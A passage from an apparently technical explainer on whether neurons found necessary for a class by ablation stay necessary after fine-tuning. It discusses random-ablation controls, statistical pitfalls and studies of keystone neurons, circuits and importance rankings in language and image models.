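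The restriction makes the p-value slightly inexact, because the chosen set no longer comes from the same pool as the random draws. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) explains when the formula is exact, including the requirement that the draws differ from each other and from the original. Accidental repeats are very unlikely among more than $10^{35}$ possible sets of twenty, and excluding 20 neurons out of 512 probably makes little difference. The exclusion could matter if the chosen set took up half of a layer.

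*Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (2026) adds a stricter baseline. It examines audio-language models that judge whether a speaker is cognitively impaired, and compares each chosen set of neurons with 20 random sets that have the same number of neurons in every layer. The selection method tends to pick neurons with particular patterns of activity, which random draws don't reproduce, so for the eight sets with the largest effects on one dataset, the researchers drew another 20 sets. They matched these within each layer on how often the neurons were active and how strongly on average.

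They did this matching without using the class labels. If the engineer matched her random neurons on their response to ski resorts, the baseline would contain neurons much like the twenty she is testing, and even important neurons might not stand out.

Having only two classes is also a problem, because anything that pushes a model away from one answer pushes it towards the other. Ablating almost any influential set of neurons would therefore seem to harm one class in particular. The same is true of a yes-or-no test of whether a photograph shows a ski resort. Ablating random sets of neurons shows how much of this shift occurs regardless of which neurons are chosen.

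#### The keystone-neuron controls

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, give a good example of a set of controls. They searched language models for neurons that are among the most active on four prompts: a general-knowledge question, a mathematics problem, a programming task and a question in Chinese. They use the term "keystone neurons" for those whose removal makes the model collapse. A "neuron" here is any single row or column of a weight matrix, including those in the attention layers. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they found 90 keystone neurons among about 1.2 million neurons.

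Setting these 90 to zero reduced the model's score to zero on all four benchmarks. The table compares this with the other ablations on two of the benchmarks.

| Neurons set to zero | General knowledge (%) | Mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3 | 49.6 |
| 90 keystone neurons | 0 | 0 |
| 90 random neurons | 70.6 | 48.6 |
| 90 random neurons from one type of module | 70.2 to 71.8 | 45.0 to 49.8 |
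| 90 neurons with large weights | 67.6 | 29.5 |
| 14,272 random neurons | 49.7 | 13.0 |
| 144,064 random neurons | 0 | 0 |

Ji and colleagues used controls by module to test whether the keystone neurons matter only because they sit in an important part of the network. They removed random neurons from each of six types of weight matrix in turn, and no removal came close to causing a collapse. But the type of matrix mattered somewhat in another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Removing random neurons from the matrix that computes attention keys lowered its mathematics score from 74.8% to 62.8%, while removing them from the other five types left it between 69.2% and 76.4%. A baseline that mixed all six types would have partly hidden this difference.

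Large weights explain more of the damage. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, removing the neurons with the largest weights reduced the mathematics score from 74.8% to 10.8%, while removing the same number of random neurons reduced it only to 68.8%. Removing the keystone neurons did the most damage, reducing the score to zero. If Ji and colleagues had compared the keystone neurons only with random ones, the keystone neurons would have looked more exceptional than they are.

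Ji and colleagues also removed increasing numbers of random neurons until the model collapsed. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still scored 4.4% on general knowledge with 100,800 removed, and scored zero with 144,064 removed. Removing the 90 keystone neurons therefore did as much damage as removing more than a thousand times as many random ones. This ratio is easier to interpret than a difference between two scores when one of them is already zero.

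As a control, Ji and colleagues replaced each keystone neuron with a random neuron from the same layer and the same type of matrix, and the model again scored zero. This shows that zeroing as such didn't cause the collapse, but it doesn't show what happens when the model loses ordinary neurons, because the keystone neurons are missing here too. Their random ablations match the keystone neurons on the type of matrix but not the layer, and matching both would have been a stronger test.

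The keystone neurons are not necessary for just one class. Guessing on the four-choice general-knowledge questions should score about 25%, so a score of zero suggests that the model no longer produces usable answers. If such a neuron were on the engineer's list, it might look necessary for ski resorts both before and after fine-tuning, because the network would need it for everything. To detect this, she has to score the other classes in both networks.

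For the twenty ski neurons, the equivalent controls would be random sets from the same layer, sets with similar average activity, the twenty other neurons with the largest weights, and random sets of 40, 80, 160 neurons and so on. She should ablate each set in both the original and the fine-tuned network. If ablating the twenty did as much damage as ablating 300 random neurons before fine-tuning, but only as much as ablating 30 afterwards, that would be a second sign of reduced dependence.

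### Errors that look like a change, or hide one

#### Keeping the old baseline

Fine-tuning can change how much damage any ablation does, so a baseline measured before fine-tuning can be wrong afterward. In the worked example, subtracting the old baseline of 3 points from the later harm of 14 would give an excess effect of 11 and a retention ratio of 0.26 instead of 0.19. The error would be much larger if ablating random sets now did 13 points of harm, because the true excess effect would be 1 and the old baseline would still give 11. When fine-tuning makes a network more robust, as *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* reports for medical models, the old baseline makes the neurons look less important than they are.

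Ji and colleagues' results suggest that such differences can be large. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, removing 7,001 random neurons lowered the mathematics score from 94.6% to 58.0%. In the instruction-tuned version, removing 11,483 random neurons lowered it only from 97.2% to 82.6%. The damage also depends on the task. Removing random neurons from a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, lowered its mathematics score by 30 points but left its general-knowledge score unchanged. The baseline therefore has to be measured separately for each class in each network.

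#### Selecting and testing on the same data

Suppose disabling the twenty neurons truly lowers accuracy on the class by 36 points, but luck adds 9 points to the drop on the photographs the researcher used to choose them. On those photographs she measures a drop of 45 points, or an excess effect of 42. After fine-tuning, she uses new photographs and measures a drop of 36 points, or an excess effect of 33. The retention ratio is 0.79 even though the network's dependence on the neurons hasn't changed. Reusing the old photographs would not reliably solve the problem, because fine-tuning can change which of them the network gets right, and that can remove some of the luck.

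The reselected set can benefit from luck in the same way. If the researcher chooses it using the test photographs, it has an unfair advantage over the original set, and the function will seem to have moved further than it has.

Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *From Heads to Neurons*, avoid this in their study of models that process images and text. They divide the data for each task into three parts that share no images. They use the first part to choose neurons, the second to tune their steering method, and the third to measure the damage from ablation. For a before-and-after test, a researcher would use the first part to choose both the original and the reselected neurons, and the third to measure all the damage.

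If a researcher keeps only the classes with a large initial effect, some of them will have been selected by chance, and their effects will tend to shrink when she measures them again. To restrict the study to such classes, she needs to remeasure the initial effect on another set of photographs.

#### Ignoring the noise in selection

Even in an unchanged network, the same selection method rarely selects exactly the same neurons when run on different photographs. Wilam selected neurons twice at the same point in training, with newly drawn prompts, and the two sets overlapped by 84%. Ji and colleagues repeated their search with five groups of prompts and divided the number of neurons two sets shared by the number in either. This ratio averaged between 74% and 97%, depending on the model.

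The baseline for overlap after fine-tuning should therefore be the overlap between repeated selections on the original network, not a perfect match. Suppose 6 of 20 neurons remain after fine-tuning. If two runs on the original network share 16 of 20, that is a large loss, but if they share only 8, most of the apparent loss is noise. The selection method also has to stay the same, because Li and Subramani found only 16% overlap between the neurons selected by the two methods they compared.

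Fine-tuning is partly random because the examples usually come in random order, so the result of one run may not be typical. Repeating the fine-tuning several times would show whether it is. Training another copy of the network further on the original photographs would show how much of the change is due to the new photographs.

#### Dividing by a small number

The retention ratio is unstable when the initial excess effect is small. In the network that Chouman and colleagues tested, ablating eight filters had an excess effect of 34.7 points averaged across classes, but only 4.7 points for deer. Suppose that fine-tuning changed nothing and that each measurement could be off by 3 points either way. The ratio would lie between 0.84 and 1.19 for a class with the average effect, but between 0.22 and 4.5 for deer. A researcher could conclude that the deer filters had lost most of their importance,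 or that they had become four times as important, even though the network's dependence on them had not changed.

It is safer to report both excess effects alongside the ratio, and to omit the ratio for classes where the initial effect isn't clearly above zero. The same problem makes averaging ratios over classes risky, since a single class like deer can dominate the average.

#### Testing a class that the network has partly lost

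When a network forgets a class during fine-tuning, ablation has little accuracy left to remove, which caps the retention ratio. If accuracy on the class in the worked example had dropped to 20%, with guessing at 10%, the ratio couldn't be much above 0.24, even if all the remaining above-chance accuracy depended on the original set. Li and Subramani had a similar problem when they measured necessity at successive points in the pretraining of a language model, OLMo-2-1B. They found the results hard to interpret because the model's accuracy was around chance for most of training.

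Dividing the drop in accuracy by the network's accuracy above chance makes the original and fine-tuned networks more comparable, but it also magnifies noise when the network's accuracy is already close to chance. Measuring the change in the margin can help, because the margin can still fall when the network's answer is already wrong.

Accuracy can also mislead in the opposite case. Suppose fine-tuning raises the typical margin from 4 to 8 while the twenty neurons still contribute 5. Before fine-tuning, ablating them reduced the margin to −1 and changed the answer. Afterwards, ablating them leaves a margin of 3, so the answer stays correct. The neurons affect the margin as much as before, but ablating them no longer affects accuracy. An engineer who wants to switch off the label needs the accuracy result, because ablating these neurons will no longer do that, but the margin is the better guide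 to whether the network has reorganised.

#### Treating a non-significant result as proof of no role

In the worked example, a p-value of 0.08 means the test failed to distinguish the original set from random sets. The best estimate of its excess effect is still 8 points. To reach 0.05, the original set would have to do more harm than all but four of the 99 random sets. If the fifth most harmful random set had an effect of 16 points, the test couldn't have confirmed an excess effect of 10 points or less, so the neurons could have kept up to 24% of their original effect and still failed the test. Reporting this limit is more informative than reporting that the neurons no longer matter.

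Testing more random sets would make the p-value more precise, but not necessarily smaller. If 7 of 99 random sets do as much harm as the original one, the researcher can only estimate that between about 3% and 14% of all random sets would. Testing 999 sets would narrow that range, but the new estimate could fall on either side of 5%.

The engineer can also check what her test can detect. Wilam checked his analysis by adding artificial changes of known size and timing to his measurements and counting how often it found them. The engineer could mix the reselected ski neurons with random ones to build sets that should do varying amounts of damage, then see how much damage a set has to do before it passes her test.

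In the worked example, the evidence that necessity declined is the fall in the excess effect from 42 points to 8, and the researcher should put a confidence interval around that difference. A result that is significant before fine-tuning but not afterwards isn't enough to show a decline, because p-values of 0.04 and 0.06 can come from almost identical effects.

### The missing test on a classifier's classes

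No published study appears to have run this full test on the classes of an image or audio classifier. *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, for example, compares class-specific neurons with random ones, but in a single network with fixed weights. The evidence on whether necessity survives fine-tuning therefore comes from related settings, mostly language models. In the closest study, Wilam ablates neurons selected in an earlier version of a model from a later version, and compares the effect with ablating random sets and the later version's own set. That study, however, covers pretraining and tests constructs of a programming language.

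Two studies of image classifiers each come close to part of the test. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) labelled each of the 256 neurons in a network's last convolutional layer with the visual concept it responded to, such as dogs, before and after fine-tuning. When a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs of objects, was fine-tuned on scenes, 139 of the neurons (54%) kept the same concept, and 135 (53%) did when a network trained on scenes was fine-tuned on objects.

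Of the 117 neurons that switched concepts when the network learned scenes, 47 moved to a concept with a similar shape, 31 to one with a similar texture, 18 to one with similar colours and 13 to a similar type of object. Only 8 moved to a concept with no clear resemblance to the old one. These results concern selectivity, so they don't show whether the neurons stayed necessary.

*Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) used ablation and random controls, but removed neurons from three image classifiers before training them further, not after. The researchers grouped the neurons by the size of their weights and ran ten controls with random neurons. When ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 lost the 10% of neurons with the largest weights, their accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about 10%, no better than guessing, and 20 epochs of retraining didn't restore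 it. The networks recovered after losing any of the other groups, and sometimes did better than before. Most of the lasting damage came from removing a narrow band of neurons around the top 0.1%.

This experiment measures whether a network can learn to do without certain neurons, as judged by overall accuracy. The engineer's network still has its twenty neurons during fine-tuning, so it might keep depending on them even if it could easily learn to do without them.

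## When the same neurons stay necessary

The twenty ski neurons are still in place when the travel company starts training. Whether they stay necessary depends partly on how strongly the training works against their role, which a short run may hardly do at all.

### Why a short training run can leave roles in place

Fine-tuning usually takes fewer and smaller steps than the original training. With Adam, a common training algorithm, one step typically moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate. After 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, a weight can move by about 0.01 at most, and only if every step goes in the same direction. If the steps go up and down at random, the net change would be closer to 0.0003.

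Tiny weight changes can still add up. Suppose a neuron has 4,096 inputs of size 1 and each incoming weight moves by 0.0003. If the changes are unrelated to the inputs, they mostly cancel, and the neuron's total input shifts by about 0.02. If every change raises the total, it shifts by about 1.2. Training tends to coordinate changes this way when doing so reduces the loss, which is the error it minimises. So small weight changes preserve a neuron's role mainly when altering that role wouldn't reduce the loss on the new data.

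Examples that the network already classifies correctly with high confidence change its weights very little. With the usual classification loss, the size of the gradient with respect to the correct label's score is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives that label. The gradient is fifty times smaller at $p = 0.99$ than at $p = 0.5$. If the classifier recognises the company's ski photographs confidently, they will change the twenty neurons very little. Photographs of beaches may still change them, and if the collection contains no ski resorts, nothing will correct those changes.

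Reusing old neurons is also often the quickest way to learn something new. Suppose the company wants a label for winter holidays. The network already has neurons that respond to ski resorts, so it can learn the label by changing a few weights in the output layer. Learning new snow detectors would take far more steps. In this case, fine-tuning keeps the original computation and adds only a small transformation on top of it.

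### The wrapper account

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, argued that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities and usually adds a minimal transformation, which they called a wrapper, on top of them. A capability can therefore seem to have disappeared when the model has only stopped showing it.

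They tested the idea on synthetic tasks, where they knew what the model had to compute. They built some models with Tracr, a tool that translates a program into transformer weights, and trained others on strings from a formal grammar. In a typical task, the model counted how often one letter occurred in a string, and they then fine-tuned it to count a different letter.

To test whether the old skill was still there, Jain and colleagues pruned the fine-tuned model by deleting the few units that seemed to interfere with the old task. In many cases the old performance came back. This is good evidence that the skill had survived, because deleting a few units is very unlikely to create a counting procedure. They also trained probes that could still read the count of the original letter from the hidden activations. When they retrained the model on the old task, it improved faster than a comparison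 model that had never learned the task.

A wrapper could mislead the engineer. Suppose the company fine-tunes its classifier to label ski resorts as mountains. Accuracy on the "ski resort" label collapses, so ablating the twenty neurons does no further harm, and they look irrelevant. But they may still detect ski resorts, and the network may now need them to choose "mountain". To find out, she would have to ablate them and measure how often the network still labels photographs of ski resorts as mountains.

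However, a capability can survive fine-tuning even if the neurons necessary for it change. Jain and colleagues didn't ablate the same set of neurons before and after fine-tuning. If two groups of neurons can both support counting, fine-tuning could switch the model from relying on one to relying on the other while the count stays readable throughout. A probe wouldn't reveal the switch, because it detects information whether or not the model uses it.

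### The same components with different connections

Later work best supports the account for tasks the model could already do before fine-tuning. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024, *Fine-tuning enhances existing mechanisms*) and Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2024, *Neuroplasticity and corruption in model mechanisms*) found that fine-tuning mostly strengthened existing circuits (the parts of a network mainly responsible for performing a task), for instance by adding a few components. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025, *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*) object that such studies, including the one by Jain and colleagues, often use tasks the model has nearly mastered. For example, GPT-2 already completes about 98% of name-completion sentences correctly.

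They therefore chose arithmetic tasks that the model was bad at. Fine-tuning Pythia-1.4B, a small language model, with low-rank adapters raised its score from 18.3% to as much as 80.5% on addition and subtraction within 300, and from 15.7% to 92.7% on continuing number sequences.

Wang and colleagues mapped the model's circuit for each task at successive points in the training. A circuit's nodes are components such as attention heads and MLP blocks, and its edges carry one component's output to another. To score each edge, they corrupted the input, for instance by changing a plus to a minus, and used gradients to estimate how much the resulting change along that edge affected the loss. They kept the highest-scoring 5% of edges. On most tasks, these edges alone reproduced more than 80% of the model's performance, both before and during fine-tuning.

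From one checkpoint to the next, edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes on all three tasks the paper compares in detail. Most new nodes appeared in the middle and later layers, most edge changes occurred in the middle layers, and the early layers hardly changed. The changes became smaller as training went on.

Nodes appear to change less than edges partly because of how circuits are counted. A node normally belongs to the circuit as long as at least one of its edges does. If a node has ten edges and each independently has a 30% chance of dropping out, the node drops out only about six times in a million. Nodes would therefore look stable even if many edges changed, so this difference alone doesn't show that fine-tuning keeps the nodes and changes only the edges.

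The nodes are also coarse. An MLP block counts as one node but contains thousands of neurons, so a task could switch from relying on twenty of them to relying on twenty others without changing the list of nodes. And since a neuron's necessity depends on its connections, a neuron that responds exactly as before could stop being necessary if the edges change.

The edge changes do seem to matter for learning. When Wang and colleagues gave larger adapters to the five layers whose edges had changed most, accuracy on number sequences reached 92.2%, compared with 81.7% when they gave them to five random layers.

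However, the tasks they criticise are closer to the engineer's problem than the ones they chose. A class can have necessary neurons before fine-tuning only if the network already recognises it to some degree. If the network has nearly mastered the class, the wrapper account is a reasonable first guess. If it has to learn most of the skill during fine-tuning, there is much less dependence on particular neurons to preserve.

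### A handful of neurons that related models share

Ablation gives more direct evidence. The most dramatic results come from Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), who looked in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* for the smallest set of neurons whose removal makes a language model collapse. They added random noise to the model's input 100 times and ranked neurons by how much their activations changed on average. Then they set the top-ranked neurons to zero one after another until the model's perplexity was at least ten times higher.

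Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 5 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between five equally likely words or word fragments.

The search found three such neurons in Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and seven in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Qin and colleagues then set the same neurons to zero in other models from each family and measured perplexity on 1,000 samples of Wikipedia text.

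| Model | Neurons set to zero | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct (searched) | 3 | 6.48 | 22,315 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (base) | 3 | 5.50 | 51,351 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct (searched) | 7 | 5.54 | 3,850,230 |
| Llama-3.1-70B (base) | 7 | 4.25 | 21,410,523 |
| Llama-3-70B (base) | 7 | 4.35 | 33,289,073 |

Every model collapsed. The three damaged Llama models did much worse than random guessing, which would give a perplexity of 128,256, the number of word fragments in Llama's vocabulary. The test on the base models had no random baseline. That would be a serious gap if the effect were small, but chance is a very unlikely explanation because disabling even 1,000 random neurons did only modest damage in the two searched models.

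In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a smaller model in which the search found four critical neurons, zeroing all four raised perplexity from 17.9 to about 1.6 million, but zeroing any three raised it to no more than 24.9. A single remaining neuron was enough to prevent the collapse. If the large sets work the same way, one extra neuron able to take over in a related model could have prevented its collapse, but apparently none did.

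#### The test ran backwards

Qin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned models keep the same critical neurons. But they identified those neurons in the tuned models and then tested them in the base models, while the engineer needs to know whether neurons identified in a base model stay critical after tuning.

The direction of the test matters because a search after tuning can find only neurons that are critical by then. Suppose ten neurons are critical in a base model, and tuning makes five of them dispensable. A search in the tuned model would find the other five. Zeroing those five in the base model might also cause a collapse, and the list would then look stable even though half of the original neurons had lost their importance. Searching the base model and then testing those neurons in the tuned one would reveal the loss.

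Qin and colleagues didn't include a fresh search of the base models in this comparison either, so there is no reselected set. Another of their results suggests that the sets can change. The smallest set their search could find had seven neurons in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct but only three in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which DeepSeek made by training the Llama model further. Zeroing the original seven might still have destroyed the new model.

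#### The neurons serve language in general

These neurons are necessary across tasks, not just for one class. After Qin and colleagues zeroed them, both models they had searched scored zero on all seven benchmarks, which ranged from general knowledge to programming. When asked for the capital of France, the Llama model produced a string of backslashes. The keystone neurons that Ji and colleagues found are similar in this respect.

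That makes it easier for them to stay necessary. Almost any fine-tuning text requires a working language model, so nearly every training example pushes against losing these neurons, whereas only photographs of ski resorts push against losing a ski neuron.

Qin and colleagues also count the outputs of several kinds of weight matrix as neurons. Most of the critical ones come from the matrix that maps an MLP's hidden activations back to the model's main vector, so they are outputs of the MLP, whereas the neurons in the rest of this discussion are its hidden units.

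It is also unclear whether the models depend on any information these neurons carry. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, halving the activations of the seven neurons raised perplexity only from 5.5 to 6.1. Reversing their sign raised it to 25.8, while setting them to zero raised it to 3.85 million. The model seems to depend mainly on these outputs being large, whatever their sign. If their detailed values mattered most, reversing the sign should have been about as harmful as setting them to zero. Mean ablation, which replaces each activation with its average, would help settle this.

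The test is therefore good evidence that a few neurons can stay necessary across a family of models, but it provides much less evidence about neurons that are necessary for a single class.

### Importance rankings before and after tuning

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, followed neurons forwards through training and scored them separately for each domain, such as code, mathematics or medicine. Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each word or word fragment to only a few of them. A neuron here is one hidden unit of one expert.

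They scored a neuron's importance for a domain by the size of its contribution to the layer's output:

$$I = \lVert w \rVert \sqrt{\sum_t (p_t\, a_t)^2}$$

The sum runs over all word fragments $t$ in a set of documents from the domain. $a_t$ is the neuron's activation, $p_t$ is the weight the router gives the neuron's expert (zero if the router sends the fragment to other experts), and $\lVert w \rVert$ is the length of the neuron's outgoing weight vector. A neuron that is very active and has large outgoing weights scores highly.

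They then ranked all the neurons in a layer by this score and compared the rankings between successive versions of a model, using the same documents. The table gives the median rank correlation over eleven domains and all mixture-of-experts layers for two model families. Preference training teaches a model to favour the better of two answers.

| Training stage | OLMoE | Instella |
|---|---|---|
| Base model to supervised fine-tuning | 0.97 | 0.85 |
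| Supervised fine-tuning to preference training | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Preference training to final model | 0.999 | 0.998 |

Most of the change happened during supervised fine-tuning, which can also shift which neurons matter in other models. In Instella, this stage changed the ranking more than either of the two earlier stages did, with an average correlation of 0.85 compared with 0.92 and 0.93. The changes after supervised fine-tuning were small and had little consistent direction. When Zhou and colleagues measured Instella's changes within experts on two separate sets of documents, the results correlated at only 0.15 to 0.18. A list of important neurons made after supervised fine-tuning should therefore stay accurate longer than one made before it, at least by this measure.

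#### How much turnover a correlation can hide

A correlation of 0.97 sounds like near-perfect stability, but it describes all the neurons in a layer, and the engineer cares about a very small group at the top. An OLMoE layer has 64 experts with 1,024 neurons each, or 65,536 in all. For $n$ neurons, the rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where $d$ is the number of places a neuron moves in the ranking. Suppose the top $k$ neurons all fall to the middle, and everyone else moves up slightly to fill the gap. Each of the $k$ falls by about $n/2$ places, so $\sum d^2$ is roughly $kn^2/4$ and the correlation is about $1 - 1.5k/n$.

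If the top twenty neurons all lost their importance in this way, the correlation would still be 0.9995. If the whole top 1% (655 neurons) did, it would be about 0.985, which is higher than the 0.97 that Zhou and colleagues measured for OLMoE. The top neurons may instead have kept their places while thousands of neurons with low, nearly equal scores swapped theirs. The share of the base model's top neurons that stay at the top after tuning would distinguish these cases much better than the correlation does.

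Zhou and colleagues also found that a model can stay specialised while its important neurons change. At each checkpoint, they selected the top 6.25% of neurons for a domain twice, using different documents. Early in OLMoE's pretraining, two selections for the same domain shared about 71% of their neurons, while selections for different domains shared about 21%. This gap hardly changed during the rest of pretraining, yet the neuron rankings at the start and end correlated at only 0.34. Pretraining is far longer than most fine-tuning, but this result is a reason not to treat stable specialisation as a sign that the same neurons are involved.

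#### From importance to necessity

The score measures the size of a neuron's contribution, so it can rank a steady signal above a more informative one. But Zhou and colleagues checked it by ablation. In six released models, zeroing the top 10% of neurons for code reduced performance on two programming tests to 0.4% or less. Zeroing a random 10% never lowered performance on any of their nine tests by more than 15.9 points. So at this scale, the score does identify necessary neurons.

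But 10% of an OLMoE layer is more than 6,500 neurons, and a set that large could stay necessary even if most of its strongest members were replaced. The researchers also tested each damaged model only on the domain whose neurons they had removed, so the results don't show whether removing the code neurons would also have hurt performance on medicine or Chinese. They selected and ablated the neurons in the same model, so the results don't provide a retention ratio. OLMoE would suit an experiment to measure one, because its developers have released the model at each stage.

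Zhou and colleagues also ranked whole experts by the summed importance of their neurons, and these rankings changed less. From the base model to supervised fine-tuning, the median correlation for experts was 0.99 in OLMoE and 0.91 in Instella. During pretraining, neurons often changed rank within experts even when the way the router divided work among experts barely changed. Larger units can therefore look more stable than their parts, as with the circuits of Wang and colleagues.

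### A neuron can keep its label and lose its role

A neuron's label describes what the neuron seems to stand for. In *Flash Interpretability*, Davies (2025) labelled neurons in Llama 3.1 8B using only their weights. A neuron in one of the matrices that feed the model's MLPs has a list of incoming weights as long as the vector that the model's output layer turns into word predictions. Davies passed these weights through the output layer and used the most probable word or word fragment as the label. This took less than ten seconds for all 458,752 neurons and required no text or ablation.

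Between the base model and its instruction-tuned version, 75.4% of the neurons kept the same top label. One was neuron 1,442 in layer 26, labeled "dog". Related words such as "puppy" and translations of "dog" also scored highly for it.

The figure is a rough guide to how much meaning stayed the same. Each label is the top-ranked of 128,256 candidates, so a tiny change in the weights can replace one near-synonym with another, and some of the 24.6% of neurons whose label changed may mean much the same as before. But many neurons may have no clear meaning, and for them an unchanged label shows only that their weights didn't move far. It would help to know how many labels stay the same after a random weight change of the same size.

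Davies confirmed that the "dog" neuron could influence both models. In the base model, forcing it to strong positive values raised the probability that "My favourite animal is" would continue with "dog" to more than 0.9, and strong negative values reduced it to zero. When he fixed the neuron's output at 145 in the tuned model and asked the model about its favourite animal, it always answered with dogs, whereas the unaltered model also named elephants, cats and sloths.

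This shows that strongly activating the neuron can still produce the behaviour, but not that the tuned model depends on the neuron. Suppressing it in the base model doesn't show necessity either, because a strong negative value pushes against "dog" as well as removing the neuron's normal contribution.

A label doesn't always indicate the direction of a neuron's effect either. Davies also found a "California" neuron in the last layer. Forcing it to a strong negative value made "California" almost certain to follow "I live in". The label comes from the incoming weights, which determine what a neuron responds to, while the neuron's effect also depends on its outgoing weights and the rest of the network. Fine-tuning could therefore change a neuron's effect without changing its label.

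Similarly, the ski neurons might still respond to snow after the company's training, but ablating them could now do little harm because the holiday photographs have taught the network to recognise ski resorts by chairlifts and rental shops as well. Or one of the neurons might switch from responding to snow to responding to chairlifts and remain just as necessary. In both cases, comparing only the neurons' labels would mislead an engineer about whether her old list still works.

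## When fine-tuning changes which neurons matter

After the company fine-tunes the network, ablating the twenty ski neurons may no longer ruin its ability to recognize ski resorts. The network may rely on other neurons for this, rely less on those twenty, or have lost the ability during fine-tuning.

### A new set of important neurons

Some researchers fine-tune only the parts of a model that matter for a new task, to avoid damaging the rest. They have to choose those parts before training starts, which works well only if the same parts still matter at the end. *Beyond Static Interpretability* tests whether they do in Mistral-7B. A "neuron" in this study is a single weight, so one hidden unit contains thousands of them.

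The researchers used gradients to estimate each weight's importance by comparing the model's activations on a normal input and a corrupted one. They then fine-tuned the whole model until it solved every example of four simple tasks, and ranked the weights again. The table shows what share of the tuned model's top fifty weights was also in the top fifty of three earlier rankings.

| Task | Ranking before fine-tuning (%) | Ranking after a brief trial run (%) | Predicted ranking (%) |
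|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating an earlier pattern | 20 | 20 | 32 |
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 24 | 18 | 34 |
| Completing a sentence with a name | 26 | 20 | 34 |
| Naming the next parameter in code documentation | 20 | 18 | 30 |

The old list therefore contained only 10 to 13 of the fifty weights that mattered most after fine-tuning. That overlap is still far larger than chance would produce, since two random sets of fifty among 7 billion weights would almost never share even one.

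Two weights that feed the same hidden unit could swap places without changing what the unit does, but the overlap was just as low, at 18% to 24%, when the researchers ranked whole weight matrices. This is compatible with the high rank correlations that Zhou and colleagues found, since the correlation across a full ranking can stay high even when the top-ranked items change. It is harder to judge how much of the change is noise, because the researchers don't report how well two rankings of the same unchanged model agree when they use different examples.

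#### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

The researchers argue that old lists are most misleading for tasks the model can't yet do. This is plausible, because a model that can't add has no addition mechanism to find. But their overlap figures for old lists don't test this claim, because Mistral-7B could already do at least three of the four tasks in the table to some extent.

The model's accuracy started near zero on two unfamiliar kinds of task, evaluating logical expressions and multi-digit arithmetic. For these, the study reports how well the model learned when the researchers trained only some of its weights, but not how much the old and new lists of neurons overlapped.

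| Weights trained | Accuracy on logic (%) | Accuracy on arithmetic (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random 20% | 88.3 | 43.8 |
| Top 20% before fine-tuning | 87.5 | 55.8 |
| Top 20% after the trial run | 92.8 | 87.2 |
| Top 20% in the predicted ranking | 98.5 | 98.8 |
| All weights | 69.3 | 15.7 |

On logic, training the weights from the old list worked no better than training random ones. On arithmetic, it improved results by 12 points, compared with 55 points for training the predicted weights. The old list seems a poor guide to which weights a model needs to change when it learns something new.

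The implications for necessity are less clear. Training all the weights gave only 15.7% accuracy on arithmetic, close to the roughly 14% expected from guessing among seven options. No weights were frozen in that run, so freezing important ones can't explain the failure, and accuracy must also depend on how well the training went. A weight may also become important simply because the researchers allowed it to change.

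#### Predicting the later set from 1% of the data

To predict the later ranking, the researchers first ran a trial in which they trained the model once on 1% of the data, at 1% of the normal learning rate. A ranking made right after this trial matched the final one no better than the original ranking did, because the weights had hardly changed. But the trial showed which direction training was pushing the weights, and the researchers extended that movement.

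Let $E$ be a weight's importance score, $\theta$ the model's original weights and $\Delta\theta$ the change in them during the trial. $K$ is how many times further the full training is assumed to go, and $S$ is the rate at which the score changes as the weights change. The prediction is

$$E_{\text{after}} \approx E_{\text{before}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[S(\theta) + S(\theta + K\Delta\theta)\right] \cdot K\Delta\theta$$

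This multiplies the distance by the average of two rates, one at the start and one at the estimated end. Suppose a weight has a score of 0.2, which rises by 0.01 per trial-sized step at the start and by 0.03 at the estimated end. With $K = 50$, its predicted score is 0.2 + 0.02 × 50, or 1.2. It would overtake a weight whose score stays at 0.5.

The researchers averaged the predictions for ten values of $K$ because they could not know in advance how far the full training would go. Values between 0 and 10 worked best for familiar tasks, and values between 10 and 80 for unfamiliar ones. This is indirect evidence that learning an unfamiliar task changes a model's mechanisms more.

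However, the researchers found these ranges by checking which predictions best matched the fully fine-tuned model, so the method may do worse when that model isn't available for comparison. They also trained a small network to choose $K$ automatically, but its training used the same comparison.

Even with this advantage, the predicted top fifty missed about two thirds of the actual top fifty. The match was about as good on unfamiliar tasks, at 30% for logic and 31% for arithmetic when the researchers ranked whole matrices. The predictions got worse with more trial data and became erratic with only one or two examples.

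For the matrices with the highest predicted scores, the predicted change was at least ten times the original score. If these predictions are right, a matrix's importance before fine-tuning barely helps predict whether it will be among the most important afterwards.

The rankings are gradient estimates, so most of this evidence is not causal. In one test, the researchers intervened by running only the selected parts of the network and comparing the output with that of the tuned model's own most important parts. The KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical, was 1.49 to 1.61 for the parts selected before fine-tuning and 1.11 to 1.21 for the predicted parts.

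This test measures how well the selected parts work alone, not how the model performs without them. The engineer would have good reason to search again after fine-tuning, but no proof that her old twenty neurons had become unnecessary.

### More or less dependence on the same neurons

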